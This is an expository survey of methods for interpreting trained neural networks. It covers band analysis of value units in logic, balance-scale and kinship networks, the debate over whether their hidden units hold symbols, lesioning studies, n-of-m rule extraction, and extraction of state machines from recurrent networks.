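Dawson's geometric explanation of the bands is that many different inputs give a unit the same total, and therefore the same activity, so the activities should fall into groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because equal totals also produce equal activities in a logistic unit, and Dawson and Medler report that the 1995 study did not find bands to be typical of logistic networks. Training probably accounts for the rest. A value unit responds fully only when its total equals μ, which favours weights that cancel one another. In a logistic unit, a total of 9 produces much the same activity as a total of 6, so training favours such weights less. Later work did find bands in some logistic networks, and some networks of value units have none.

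### From recordings to definite features

Berkeley, in _What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?_, sets out the method in five steps.

1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again, and record the activity of each hidden unit for each pattern.
3. Make a jittered density plot for each hidden unit. Every pattern is one dot, whose horizontal position is the unit's activity. The vertical position is random and only keeps the dots from hiding one another.
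4. Look for bands in the plot, meaning clusters of dots with gaps between them.
5. For each band, list the input properties that all its patterns share. These are its definite features.

A definite feature can be unary or binary. A unary definite feature is an input unit that has the same value for every pattern in the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of input units that are either equal throughout the band or opposite throughout it. Both kinds can be found with simple statistics. An input with a standard deviation of zero is a unary feature, and a pair of inputs with a correlation of 1 or −1 is a binary one.

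Step four requires most of the judgment, and Berkeley calls it arguably the most crucial. Splitting one cluster into two, or merging two into one, changes the lists of definite features. A small band also tends to have more definite features than a large one, because a few patterns have more in common than many do.

### The arguments and the network

Every argument in the set has two premises and a conclusion. The first premise joins two letters with the connective "if … then", "or" or "not both … and". The second premise and the conclusion have one letter each. The letters are A, B, C and D, and any of them may be negated.

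| Type | A valid example |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B; A; therefore B |
| Modus tollens | If A then C; not C; therefore not A |
| Alternative syllogism | D or A; not D; therefore A |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both C and D; C; therefore not D |

The last two types come in two versions each, because the second premise can use either letter from the first, so there are six forms in all. The total of 576 is consistent with 48 valid and 48 invalid examples of each form, since there are 12 ordered pairs of different letters and each letter can be negated or not, which gives four versions of each pair.

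The network had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units. Fourteen inputs are just enough if two give the connective and each of the four letter positions uses three units, two to identify the letter and one to mark negation. Three outputs are also enough if two identify which of the four types an argument belongs to and one gives the verdict.

This coding explains how a list of facts about single inputs can amount to something more abstract. Suppose the codes for the letters are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two positions then hold the same letter exactly when their pairs of letter inputs match. "The conclusion repeats the first letter of the argument" therefore appears as two binary definite features, whichever letter is repeated. The classical machine looks for this kind of match when it compares the words after "if" with the other expressions on its list.

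### A unit that marks the connective

Hidden unit 8 was the easiest to read. Its plot has three clearly separate bands, each containing 192 arguments that share one connective. The definite features are the values of inputs 3 and 4, which encode the connective.

A made-up unit shows how one set of weights could produce these bands. It has a bias of 0.47 (equivalent to a μ of −0.47), weights of −0.22 from input 3 and 0.59 from input 4, and no connection to the other inputs. The sums below include the bias, so the activity is exp(−π × sum²). Only the last column comes from the real network.

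| Connective | Inputs 3 and 4 | Sum | Activity | Mean activity of unit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| or | 0, 1 | 0.47 + 0.59 = 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| if … then | 1, 1 | 0.47 − 0.22 + 0.59 = 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| not both … and | 1, 0 | 0.47 − 0.22 = 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Berkeley calls unit 8 a connective detector. As Berkeley points out in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, the network has to detect the connective somewhere to tell valid from invalid arguments in this set. But nobody could have predicted before looking that one unit would detect it without the others and respond to nothing else.

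It is less clear how much the rest of the network relies on the difference between 0.03 and 0.11. The connection would need a weight of about 6 for this gap of 0.08 to shift an output unit's total by 0.5. Training may have produced such a weight, but other units also respond to the connective, so the network may distinguish "or" from "if … then" elsewhere. The plot shows that the unit's activity carries the information, but a recording alone can't show whether the network uses it.

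### A unit that is harder to label

Most of the hidden units were less tidy. Unit 3 also has three bands, but no single description covers what it does.

| Band | Arguments | Median activity | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 0.00 | none |
| B | 12 | 0.81 | The conclusion has the first letter of the first premise, and the second premise has its second letter; the connective is "or"; the first letter is negated; the second premise and the conclusion are not |
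| C | 86 | 0.99 | The conclusion has the first letter of the first premise, and the second premise has its second letter |

(The counts add up to 554, so 22 arguments are missing from the published figures.)

Several other units also had a band near zero without definite features. Berkeley and colleagues concluded that such a band holds all the arguments to which the unit's other bands don't respond. The argument "Not A or B; B; therefore A" fits the description of band B. Any argument that fits this description is invalid, because if A is false and B is true, both premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. The 12 arguments in the band match the 12 ways of choosing two letters, so the band may well contain a single invalid form with every choice of letters. The arguments are unlikely to share so much by accident, because in 12 arguments picked at random, any one input would have roughly one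 chance in 2,000 of being constant.

The table also shows that the definite features shared by all the arguments in a band can occur in arguments outside it. For example, every argument in band B has both of the features listed for band C. By the plan above, 144 valid arguments alone have these two features, far more than bands B and C hold together, so some of them must leave the unit at zero. The list for band C is therefore not enough to predict which arguments would activate the unit.

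### The network's rule for modus ponens

The bands are more informative when the ten hidden units, numbered 0 to 9, are read together. Berkeley reports that every valid modus ponens argument in the set produces the same combination of bands, with units 2, 7 and 8 in band B and the other seven in band A.

Band B of unit 8 is the one for "if … then". In band A, unit 3 is silent, as it should be, since in modus ponens the second premise takes up the first letter and not the second. (Berkeley's explanation of the pattern also puts unit 1 in band B, so either the pattern or the explanation has a misprint.)

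Combining the definite features of these bands gives a list of conditions that can be compared with the textbook rule. The antecedent is the part after "if" and the consequent is the part after "then".

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if … then" | yes | yes |
| The second premise has the same letter as the antecedent | yes | yes |
| The conclusion has the same letter as the consequent | yes | yes |
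| The antecedent and the second premise are both negated or both not | yes | yes |
| The consequent and the conclusion are both negated or both not | yes | no |

Without the last check, "if A then B; A; therefore not B" would pass as a valid modus ponens. Berkeley attributes the omission to the restricted training set. Each "if … then" premise appears in four arguments, two of them valid. Suppose the two invalid ones are the classic fallacies. "If A then B; B; therefore A" fails the checks on letters, and "If A then B; not A; therefore not B" fails the check on whether the antecedent and the second premise agree. Then no argument in the set fails only the last check, so leaving it out would never cause an error during training.

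All the valid modus ponens arguments satisfy the fifth condition, but it is missing from the network's rule. The rule includes only properties shared by every argument in at least one of the ten bands. Each band also contains arguments of other kinds, and not all of those satisfy the fifth condition.

The missing check also makes the interpretation testable. If the list of conditions is right and complete, the trained network should accept "if A then B; A; therefore not B", which it has never seen. If it rejected the argument, some unit would have to respond to whether the conclusion is negated in a way that the definite features didn't capture. All 576 arguments served both to train the network and to find the bands, so testing it on new arguments would give better evidence than re-examining those.

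According to Dawson, modus ponens was one of several rules of this kind in the network. Others were less traditional but could still be written in classical form.

### Classical inside, but not a mere implementation

In *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations of classical theories*, Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) concluded from this work that a network can look very classical inside, but that interpreting it can still provide a theory of cognition that cannot be dismissed as a mere implementation of a classical theory.

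The first conclusion challenges connectionists who said, without inspecting them, that networks don't use rules. The second challenges Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that psychologists can ignore a network that merely implements a classical theory, because that view assumes someone already has the theory. The network's less traditional rules, such as a modus ponens rule with a check missing, aren't in any logic textbook, and nobody gave them to the network. Researchers found them by inspecting its hidden units. If people used the same shortcuts, psychologists would have learned something from the network that they didn't learn from logic.

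A defender of the classical view can reply that the network still implements a set of rules, just not the textbook set. That seems right, and it doesn't conflict with the second conclusion, which depends on the word "mere". The two sides would then disagree only about how to find the right classical theory, a much smaller disagreement than their original one.

However, the network may be less classical than it looks. The 14 inputs are already divided into antecedent, consequent, second premise and conclusion, so the network never had to learn that an argument has these parts. Lachter and Bever made a similar complaint about the past-tense network. The method also favors a classical reading, because definite features are defined as conditions on inputs. If each input stands for part of an argument, any band with definite features will read like a condition in a rule.

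Still, one combination of bands covers valid modus ponens for every choice of letters, with or without negation. This is the study's best evidence for something like a rule with variables. The bands might have had no definite features, or each pair of letters might have had its own combination, which would have looked much more like a memorized list.

The rule's variables are very limited. Each position holds one of four letters, so the network can't take an antecedent such as "the valve is shut and either the pump or the gauge has failed". Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition is that complex representations are built from simpler ones, to any depth, and this task never requires such representations. The network also only judges conclusions it is given, whereas the classical machine has to copy the consequent and produce it as an answer.

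Bechtel, who helped devise the task, warned in 1994 that researchers who look for equivalents of symbolic operations may miss the most interesting things in a network. Dawson quotes the warning in *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*. It applies less to this study's method, which lists everything that the patterns in a band share before comparing the list with textbook rules, than to what people remember of the study. They remember modus ponens and unit 8, not the lopsided bands of unit 3. Berkeley took the results as a sign that symbols and subsymbols may not differ much, a conclusion that *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls premature.

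### Where the bands run out

Even in the logic network, the method did not explain everything. One of the ten hidden units had no distinct bands, and "almost all" of the bands in the other nine had an interpretation, according to the summary of the 1995 paper.

Clear bands don't guarantee definite features either. The top band of the chord unit described earlier holds all the sixths and major sevenths, which follows from the weights because each of these chords has two notes from each group. But no single note is on in all 24 chords or off in all of them, so the band has no unary feature. Nor does it have a binary feature, which would require two notes that are always equal or always opposite. Someone who followed the five steps would write "no definite features" beside this band even though its meaning is simple, because unary and binary features cover one or two inputs at a time and this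 property involves all twelve.

In other networks the bands have definite features, but these make sense only in combination with the bands of other units. Dawson accepts this and describes banding as one tool among several. The method also needs inputs that mean something individually, such as a letter or a mushroom's odour. A reader would learn very little from finding that a pixel has the same value in every picture in a band. And someone has to look at a plot for every hidden unit, which is impractical for a network with a million of them.

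### A network for the balance scale

In *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale Task*, Dawson and Zimmerman (2003) analysed a network whose hidden units had no simple labels. In the task, which comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, a child sees a beam with weights on one peg on each side and has to say which side will go down, or whether the beam will balance. The correct method is to multiply the weight on each side by its distance from the centre and compare the two products, called torques.

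The network was trained on all 625 problems possible with five pegs and up to five weights on each side. It had 20 inputs, ten for each side. Five of the ten represented weight, with as many switched on as there were weights, and the other five represented distance, with only the one for the peg in use switched on. After 4,120 passes through the problems, four hidden value units and two output units were enough to get every answer right.

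Every hidden unit combined weight and distance from both sides, so none represented a single quantity such as the weight on the left. A value unit adds up its inputs and cannot multiply one by another, so Dawson and Zimmerman guessed that the units were adding weight and distance on each side and comparing the sums. They tested this by correlating each unit's total input with this additive rule and with the torque rule, which multiplies weight by distance on each side, over all 625 problems. The absolute correlations were 0.97, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.97 with the additive rule, and 0.92, 0.92, 0.87 and 0.92 with the torque rule. Dawson and Zimmerman concluded that the hidden units compute the additive rule, and that this rule solves every problem in the training set.

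The additive rule, which adds the number of weights to the peg number on each side, doesn't always predict correctly which side goes down. Put one weight on peg 5 on the left and two weights on peg 3 on the right. The sums are 6 and 5, so the rule predicts that the left side goes down. But the torques are 5 and 6, so the right side goes down. The rule gets 52 of the 625 problems wrong, mostly by predicting balance when the beam tips. More hidden units wouldn't help if they all registered only the difference between the sums. Two weights on peg 3 on the left and one weight on peg 3 on the right give sums of 5 and 4, the same difference as in the first problem, but here the left side goes down. The network gets both problems right, so its units must register something besides that difference.

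The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a hidden unit can compare two products by adding if its connection weights are spaced like logarithms. This network could learn such a spacing because each peg has its own input and each extra weight on the scale switches on another input. Over the 625 problems, a sum of logarithms correlates 0.97 with the additive rule and 0.92 with the torque rule, which matches the published figures for three of the four hidden units. A unit that followed the additive rule exactly would have correlations of 1.00 and 0.95.

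So these units may have been comparing torques. The match doesn't prove it, since other uneven spacings would give similar correlations, and confirming it would require looking at the weights. But it does show how a reading with a correlation of 0.97 can still miss the small difference that makes the answers right. Checking the proposed rule against the network's own answers would have exposed the problem.

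Other parts of the interpretation don't depend on the additive rule. Each of the four units responds to a different range of differences between the sides. A large difference strongly activates a single unit, while a small one moderately activates several, and the output depends on the combination. This is coarse coding, in which units with overlapping responses jointly identify something that none identifies alone. Dawson and Zimmerman sorted the problems by the activity of all four units and got seven groups: three in which the left side goes down, three in which the right side does, and one in which the sides balance. The groups for each side differed in how far apart the torques were.

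This grouping led to a prediction about people. The psychologist Robert Siegler had proposed in 1976 that children work through a series of questions, such as which side has more weight and, if the weights are equal, which is farther out. On that theory, response time should depend on how many questions a problem requires. Judging by the network's groups, it should instead depend on the difference between the torques. Zimmerman tested adults on a large set of problems for her 1999 thesis, and their response times varied with the torque difference, not with Siegler's problem types. Pilot studies with eight-year-olds gave the same result. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley had this kind of result in mind when they denied that such models are mere implementations. However, people are slower at close comparisons of many kinds, so quite different models would have made the same prediction.

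## How a network combines the features its units detect

Hidden unit 8 of the logic network has three levels of activity, one for each connective. Berkeley made a cautious case for calling each level a symbol for its connective in the 2000 paper that set out the five steps of the band method. Dawson, who had worked on the network with him, disagreed, and they were still arguing about it in 2006. Their dispute was partly about what a symbol is and partly about what the rest of a network does with the activity of a unit like this one.

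### Two definitions of a symbol

Berkeley took his broad definition of a symbol from Vera and Simon (1993). *Situated Action* was a reply to researchers who thought that people often respond directly to their surroundings, without an internal model made of symbols. It defines a symbol as any pattern that can designate or denote something. The sight of a cat may create a pattern in memory that designates the cat, and another pattern may designate the act of petting it. The patterns can be electrical states of a computer or arrangements of neurons, and they don't have to correspond to words.

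Vera and Simon applied this definition to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, replied that including ALVINN stretched the idea of a symbol system too far. According to Berkeley, they agreed that a symbol must designate something but added that it must have "combinatorial power", meaning roughly that it can join with other symbols to form larger structures. For example, the position of the needle on a car's fuel gauge designates the amount of fuel in the tank, but nobody can combine two needle positions to make a statement. Touretzky had earlier suggested, in *Issues in Symbol Processing* (1987), that progress in connectionism might require researchers to rebuild the symbolic level rather than reject it.

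Berkeley applied both definitions to the dots in the plot of unit 8, where each dot shows the unit's activity for one argument. A dot designates a connective, so it is a symbol under Vera and Simon's broad definition but only a representation under Touretzky and Pomerleau's. Berkeley didn't choose between them, but concluded that if the broad definition is right, symbols and subsymbols may differ less than people had supposed, and that there was a prima facie case for calling networks symbolic systems.

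Vera and Simon's broad definition of a symbol also requires that the system can compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match, and that it can use a pattern to reach the thing it designates. So whether the activity of unit 8 is a symbol, even in this broad sense, depends on what the output units do with it.

### The objection from processing

Darren Piercey and Michael Dawson made this their main objection in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (1999), a reply to an earlier version of Berkeley's paper. They argued that the logic network was unusual, because in most networks of value units a single band doesn't stand for anything that a classical theory would treat as a symbol. They added that even when a band does have a simple meaning, the network doesn't combine it with others symbolically. A classical program builds expressions from symbols and takes them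 apart again, whereas an output unit only adds up weighted activities. In their view, Vera and Simon had considered what a symbol stands for but ignored the operations that use it.

This is a good reason to look beyond the labels on the bands, but arithmetic alone can't show whether a network solves problems in a non-classical way, because every neural network multiplies and adds, including one that implements a classical machine. Piercey and Dawson therefore needed to show how a particular network combines its features, and they used one that answers questions about families.

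### The kinship network

The task comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1986 trained a network on two family trees with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as James and "father", the network had to produce the right name, in this case Andrew. The two trees allow 104 questions of this kind, and Hinton used 100 of them for training.

Each tree has 12 people in three generations. Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married and have two children. Arthur and Jennifer each married someone from outside these two families.

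Piercey and Dawson used six families with this structure. Each family gives 52 questions, so there were 312 in all. Their network had 21 input units, 6 hidden units and 9 output units, and all the hidden and output units were value units. Twelve of the inputs represented the relationship, with one switched on and the rest off. The other nine represented the person: three digits for the family, one for sex, two for the generation and three to distinguish people of the same sex and generation. The nine outputs used the same code for the answer. If Victoria belongs to family 1, for example, she and her parents have these codes:

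| Person | Family | Male | Generation | Number within generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 001 | 0 | 10 | 010 |
| Christopher | 001 | 1 | 01 | 001 |
| Penelope | 001 | 0 | 01 | 001 |

Normally, only one of the last three digits is on. The two grandchildren each have two aunts and two uncles, and the network represents both aunts or both uncles by turning on two of these digits.

Training took 2,734 passes through the questions. It stopped when every output unit had an activity of at least 0.9 where the correct value was 1 and at most 0.1 where it was 0.

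All six hidden units had clear bands. Unit 0 had one band of 52 questions for each of the six families. Unit 4 had separate bands for families 1, 5 and 6, and one shared band near zero for the other three. The remaining four units responded to positions in the tree regardless of family, so the network could use them in the same way for all six families.

### Finding Victoria's father

A few bands in those four units, such as a band in unit 3 for questions about Victoria's brother, each pick out one person, but most cover several. Piercey and Dawson explain that the network can still identify a single person by coarse coding, combining units with overlapping responses as the balance-scale network did. They say coarse coding is also the accepted explanation of hyperacuity, in which a perceptual system makes finer distinctions than any of its components can.

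Piercey and Dawson illustrate this with the question "Who is Victoria's father?", which puts each of the four units into one band. The table below gives the properties they found for these bands, and the last column lists the members of Victoria's family who could be the answer to a question with those properties.

| Hidden unit | Questions in the band | Properties of those questions | Possible answers |
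|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | The relationship is neither aunt nor uncle | All 12 people |
| 2 | 12 | They ask for the father or mother of woman 2 in the second generation | Christopher, Penelope |
| 3 | 36 | They ask for the husband or wife of person 2 in the first generation, or for the father or mother of person 2 in the second | Christopher, Penelope, Andrew, Christine |
| 5 | 156 | The relationship is nephew, uncle, brother, father, son or husband | The six men |

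Christopher is the only person in all four rows. If the question is about Victoria's mother instead, units 1, 2 and 3 stay in the same bands, but unit 5 moves to a band for questions about mothers, which leaves only Penelope. Her code differs from Christopher's only in the digit for sex, so only one output has to change.

The example is less coarse than it first appears, because unit 2 narrows the answer to two people and unit 5 rules out one of them. Units 1 and 3 rule out nobody else. They presumably matter more for other questions, because 240 of the 312 questions put unit 2 in a band with no definite features.

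It is also unsurprising that the bands together identify the answer, because any network that solves the task must have hidden activities that together distinguish the answers. The output units receive only the activities of the six hidden units. If two questions with different answers produced the same six activities, the network would get at least one of them wrong, and it gets none wrong. The informative finding is that this network usually spreads the distinction over several units rather than giving each person a unit or a band.

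Piercey and Dawson say that the output units intersect the sets of people. In the table, this is done by crossing names off a list, but an output unit has only a weighted sum. Someone would have to follow the activities through the output weights to check whether the sum gives the same result for the same reason.

### How much the code supplies

Much of the task is easy because the code already separates family, sex and generation. The answer always belongs to the same family as the person in the question, so the network can copy the first three digits. The relationship alone determines the answer's sex. Half the relationships, such as father and nephew, apply only to men, and the big band of unit 5 contains exactly the 156 questions that use them.

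The answer's generation is almost as simple to work out. Fathers, mothers, uncles and aunts are one generation earlier than the person in the question. Sons, daughters, nephews and nieces are one generation later, and brothers, sisters, husbands and wives are in the same generation. So a rule that ignores who is related to whom could supply six of the nine digits, and only the last three require the facts in the family tree.

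Hinton's network started with less information than Piercey and Dawson's. It had a separate input unit for each of the 24 people, and nothing in the input marked a person's family or generation, so training had to find those properties. The two family units in Piercey and Dawson's network show that training kept the family separate from the rest of the question, but they don't show that training found the families.

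### Why one family unit isn't enough

Piercey and Dawson argue that the network needs both kinds of unit, even though the family units look like the best candidates for symbols because most of their bands stand for a single family. They say that without unit 0, unit 4 would not produce the right family by itself when asked about family 5, even though it has a band just for that family. They infer this from their interpretation and report no test of it.

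The network can't rely on unit 0 alone either, even though unit 0 has a separate band for every family, because of the order of the bands. If the letters of the bands follow the level of activity, as they do in the logic network, unit 0's bands hold families 3, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 4, from lowest to highest. An output value unit that depended only on unit 0 would be on over one continuous range of unit 0's activity and off everywhere else.

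- The first digit of the family code is 1 for families 4, 5 and 6. These have the three highest bands, so one range can cover them.
- The second digit is 1 for families 2, 3 and 6. Any range that covers families 3 and 2 also includes family 1, which lies between them.
- The third digit is 1 for families 1, 3 and 5. Any range that covers families 1 and 5 also includes family 2.

Unit 0 can therefore supply the first digit, but the other two need another source. The four units for positions in the tree ignore the family, so only unit 4 can help. This supports Piercey and Dawson's view that a band can have a simple meaning for a researcher without being a complete representation for the network. A person with the table of bands can name the family from unit 0's activity, but an output unit can't, because it can only compare a sum with one preferred value.

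At a higher level, the process still resembles a rule with a variable, "copy the family, whatever it is", because the network gives the answer the same family as the person in the question and uses the same four units for every tree. This resemblance is only suggestive without a test, and an unused combination in the three-digit code, 111, would make a good one. A network that had learned to copy the family should answer a question about family 111 with a member of family 111, whereas one that had learned six separate cases might produce anything.

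Inside a family, the solution looks less classical. A classical program might define an uncle as a parent's brother or the husband of a parent's sister, and answer questions about uncles by reusing those relationships. The network has a separate input for "uncle", and none of its bands corresponds to "brother" applied to "parent". One band of unit 1 combines questions that ask for Christopher and Penelope's son with questions that ask for the grandchildren's aunts and uncles. Arthur is the answer to the first and one of the answers to the questions about uncles. This suggests that training grouped some questions by their answers rather than by the definitions of the relationships.

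Most of the band descriptions in Piercey and Dawson's table are lists of alternatives, which makes the evidence weaker than if each band had a simple description. A long enough list can describe any set of questions, so a list doesn't show that the network treats the items on it as one kind of thing. But the absence of anything like "a parent's brother" is a better reason to call the network non-classical than its use of arithmetic.

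### The ablation dispute

Dawson and Piercey returned to the argument in 2001 with lesioning studies, in which they damaged the trained logic network and examined the effects on its performance. They concluded that Berkeley's claim was premature, arguing that what a band designates to a researcher can be quite different from what it designates to the network's output units.

Unit 8 shows how the information a researcher can read from a unit could differ from what the rest of the network can use. A researcher can tell the unit's three bands apart, but the bands for "or" and "if … then" are so close together that, unless its outgoing weights are large, the unit in practice only separates "not both … and" from the other connectives. Silencing the unit sets its activity to 0, which is very close to its normal activity for "or", so performance should fall least on arguments with "or". A large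 drop on "not both … and" wouldn't show that the unit had no information about the other connectives.

Berkeley repeated the lesioning studies and published his reply in 2006. He found that the effects depended on Dawson and Piercey's choice of threshold function, which converts an output unit's activity into an answer. When he used one much closer to that in the original studies, the significant effects disappeared.

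A made-up example shows how a threshold can create such an effect. Suppose an output value unit should be on for three arguments, one with each connective. Before the lesion, its total input in all three cases is exactly the value that activates it most, so its activity is 1. Unit 8 connects to it with a weight of 2. Silencing unit 8 therefore shifts the total input by twice unit 8's activity before the lesion, and the formula for value units gives the output unit's new activity.

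| Connective | Activity lost | Shift in total | New output | Correct if the cutoff is 0.5? | Correct if the cutoff is 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| or | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.99 | yes | yes |
| if … then | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | yes | no |
| not both … and | 0.82 | 1.64 | 0.00 | no | no |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the lesion seems to affect only "not both … and", and a researcher would report a clear difference between that connective and "if … then". With a cutoff of 0.9, both fail and the difference disappears, although the lesion and the network are the same. If a researcher compared hundreds of arguments this way, the difference could be highly significant with one cutoff and absent with the other.

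A threshold is sometimes necessary, because a network that has to give a yes or no needs some way to turn an output of 0.86 into one or the other. But a conclusion about what the hidden units contribute should hold for any reasonable threshold. Researchers can also avoid relying on a threshold by measuring how far each output moves instead of counting errors.

### Lesions in another logic network

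The same issue affects a later study that seems to support Dawson and Piercey. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained a separate network of value units, with nine hidden units rather than ten, on the logic task. They silenced one hidden unit at a time by fixing its activity at zero, ran all 576 arguments again and counted the errors.

Some of the results were clear-cut. Silencing unit 6 made the network get all 192 arguments with "not both … and" wrong and caused no other errors. Silencing unit 5 did the same for the 192 arguments with "if … then". Silencing unit 8, which had no interpretable structure in this network, caused no errors.

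Medler and colleagues also examined what the hidden units responded to. Unit 6 specialized in "not both … and", as the errors after silencing it suggested. Unit 5, however, responded to "if … then" as well as "not both … and", although silencing it harmed performance only on the first. They concluded that the errors alone would have given a mistaken picture of the network's internal structure, and they warned neuroscientists against assigning functions to parts of the brain based only on the effects of damage.

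Unit 5 seems to carry information the outputs don't need, but the scoring method may have hidden its effect. Medler and colleagues applied a threshold that turned every response into a definite choice before they counted it. Silencing unit 5 may have shifted the outputs for "not both … and" without moving any of them past the threshold, as happens to "if … then" in the middle row of the made-up example. If so, the output units did use unit 5 for those arguments, and the error counts don't show it. The total failures on a single connective are much harder to attribute to the threshold, since changing it is unlikely to correct the responses to all 192 arguments.

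They also trained a network of logistic units on the same task. Silencing one of its units caused 194 errors on average, compared with 121 in the network of value units. All but one of the logistic units contributed to at least three of the four types of argument, so the clean results for units 5 and 6 may be partly due to the choice of value units.

### What remains of the objection

Berkeley's reply removes the evidence from the lesions, but it doesn't show that the logic network combines its bands symbolically. Piercey and Dawson analyzed the kinship network before the lesioning studies, and their analysis doesn't depend on them. The point that researchers should interpret bands in combination doesn't depend on those studies either, because it follows from how an output unit works.

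The same contribution can raise or lower a value unit's output. Suppose a hidden unit adds 0.3 to the total of an output unit. If the total was 0.3 below the preferred value, the output rises from 0.75 to 1. If the total was already at the preferred value, the output falls from 1 to 0.75. A label on the hidden unit's band therefore can't show whether the unit counts for or against an answer, because that depends on the activity of the other hidden units.

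A process can depend on context in this way and still be symbolic. The word "not" also has opposite effects in different sentences, making true statements false and false ones true, but logicians handle it with a simple rule. Berkeley's evidence for a modus ponens rule was also a combination of bands.

On the narrow definition, neither network has symbols. Berkeley accepted this for the logic network, whose hidden activities never form an expression that can become part of a larger one. On the broad definition, the activity of unit 8 may be a symbol if the output units use it to distinguish the connectives. Berkeley's finding about the threshold does not show whether they do, and the weights from unit 8 to the output units would be the obvious thing to check.

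## Extracting rules and state machines from trained networks

Sometimes a researcher can work out what a unit does from its weights alone. Alexander and Mozer did this for units with an S-shaped activation function in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. For each unit, they looked for the simple rule whose ideal weights were closest to the unit's actual weights.

### Turning weights into a rule

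The rules are *n*-of-*m* rules, each true when at least *n* of its *m* conditions hold. For example, a motion that passes if at least two of three committee members vote for it follows a 2-of-3 rule. If *n* is 1, the rule means "or", and if *n* equals *m*, it means "and". Such rules suit these units because the units add up their inputs and turn on when the total is high enough.

Suppose each input is +1 for true and −1 for false. A unit that follows an n-of-m rule perfectly has a weight of *p* from each input that should be true, −*p* from each that should be false and 0 from the rest. Its bias is (1 + *m* − 2*n*)*p*. Alexander and Mozer call this pattern a template, and they match it to a real unit in three steps.

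1. List the candidate templates. Each choice of *n* and *m* needs at most one, which uses the *m* inputs with the largest weights, ignoring sign. Templates whose bias has the wrong sign drop out. For a unit with ten inputs, this reduces 393,660 possible rules to 30.
2. For each candidate, calculate the *p* that brings it closest to the real weights. If *S* is the sum of the *m* largest weights, ignoring sign, and *b* is the real bias, then *p* = (*S* + (1 + *m* − 2*n*)*b*) / (*m* + (1 + *m* − 2*n*)²).
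3. Choose the candidate that is closest to the real weights.

Here is a made-up unit with five inputs and its closest template:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 3.1 | 2.8 | −2.9 | 3.2 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| 3 of (A, B, not C, D) | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

For this rule, *m* is 4, *n* is 3 and *S* is 12.0, so *p* = (12.0 + 3.0)/5 = 3.0. Alexander and Mozer measure the error as the squared distance between template and unit, divided by the squared length of the unit's weights. The error is 0.3 percent for this rule and 18 percent for the next best. The unit's total input is at least 2.4 whenever the rule is true and at most −2.2 whenever it is false, so the unit and the rule agree on all 32 possible inputs.

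In one of Alexander and Mozer's tests, a network had to determine whether exactly two of six attributes had the first of their possible values. No single unit of this kind can compute "exactly two". The extracted rules showed that one hidden unit detected at least two such attributes, the other at least three, and the output unit turned on when the first was on and the second was off. The hand-made network for "exactly one of two statements" works the same way. Both the trained network and its rules classified all 432 test cases correctly.

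### When the translation fails

The rules were less faithful to a network that recognized promoters, a kind of DNA sequence. The network classified 94.2 percent of new cases correctly, compared with 87.6 percent for the rules. For networks that predicted politicians' parties from their votes or diagnosed breast tumours, the difference in accuracy was less than one percentage point.

The method assumes that units are almost fully on or off. Suppose the inputs to the made-up unit are hidden units whose activities reach only 0.4 and −0.4. If the conditions on A, B and C hold and the one on D doesn't, the rule is true. But the total input is 0.4 × 5.6 − 3.0, or about −0.8, so the unit stays off. Alexander and Mozer therefore recommend checking *p* as well as the error, because a small *p* suggests that some units are between on and off.

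Distributed coding often relies on activations between fully on and fully off, as in the balance-scale network, and translating them into true or false loses that information. Even when every unit is fully on or off, a rule such as "3 of hidden units 1, 4, 7 and 9" explains little unless each of those units represents something on its own.

Successfully translating a network into rules is also weak evidence that the network is classical, because a long enough rule can describe whatever a unit with on-off inputs and output computes. A short, accurate rule shows that the unit computes a simple function, but n-of-m rules, like the decision tree for mushrooms, are classical only in a weak sense.

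### From hidden vectors to a state machine

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it computes a new hidden vector from that symbol and the previous hidden vector, so it can carry information from the beginning of a string to the end. Its natural classical counterpart is a finite-state machine, whose only memory is its current state. The machine has a fixed set of states, including one starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. It accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

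*Automata in Space* (Llarena, 2024) uses parity as an example. A machine that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

To extract such a machine from a network, a researcher typically goes through five steps.

1. Train the network on a formal language, meaning a set of strings with an exact definition, until it accepts the strings in the language and rejects others.
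2. Run many strings through it and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
3. Divide the vectors into groups, for instance with a grid or a clustering program. (Bands divide the activity of a single unit in a similar way.)
4. Record which group follows each group after each symbol, and whether the network accepts there.
5. Merge any groups that no further input could distinguish.

For a network that has learned parity, the fourth step might produce this table:

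| Group | Network accepts? | Next group after 0 | Next group after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (start) | no | R | Q |
| Q | yes | Q | R |
| R | no | R | Q |

P and R give the same answer and lead to the same groups, so the researcher merges them and gets the two-state machine.

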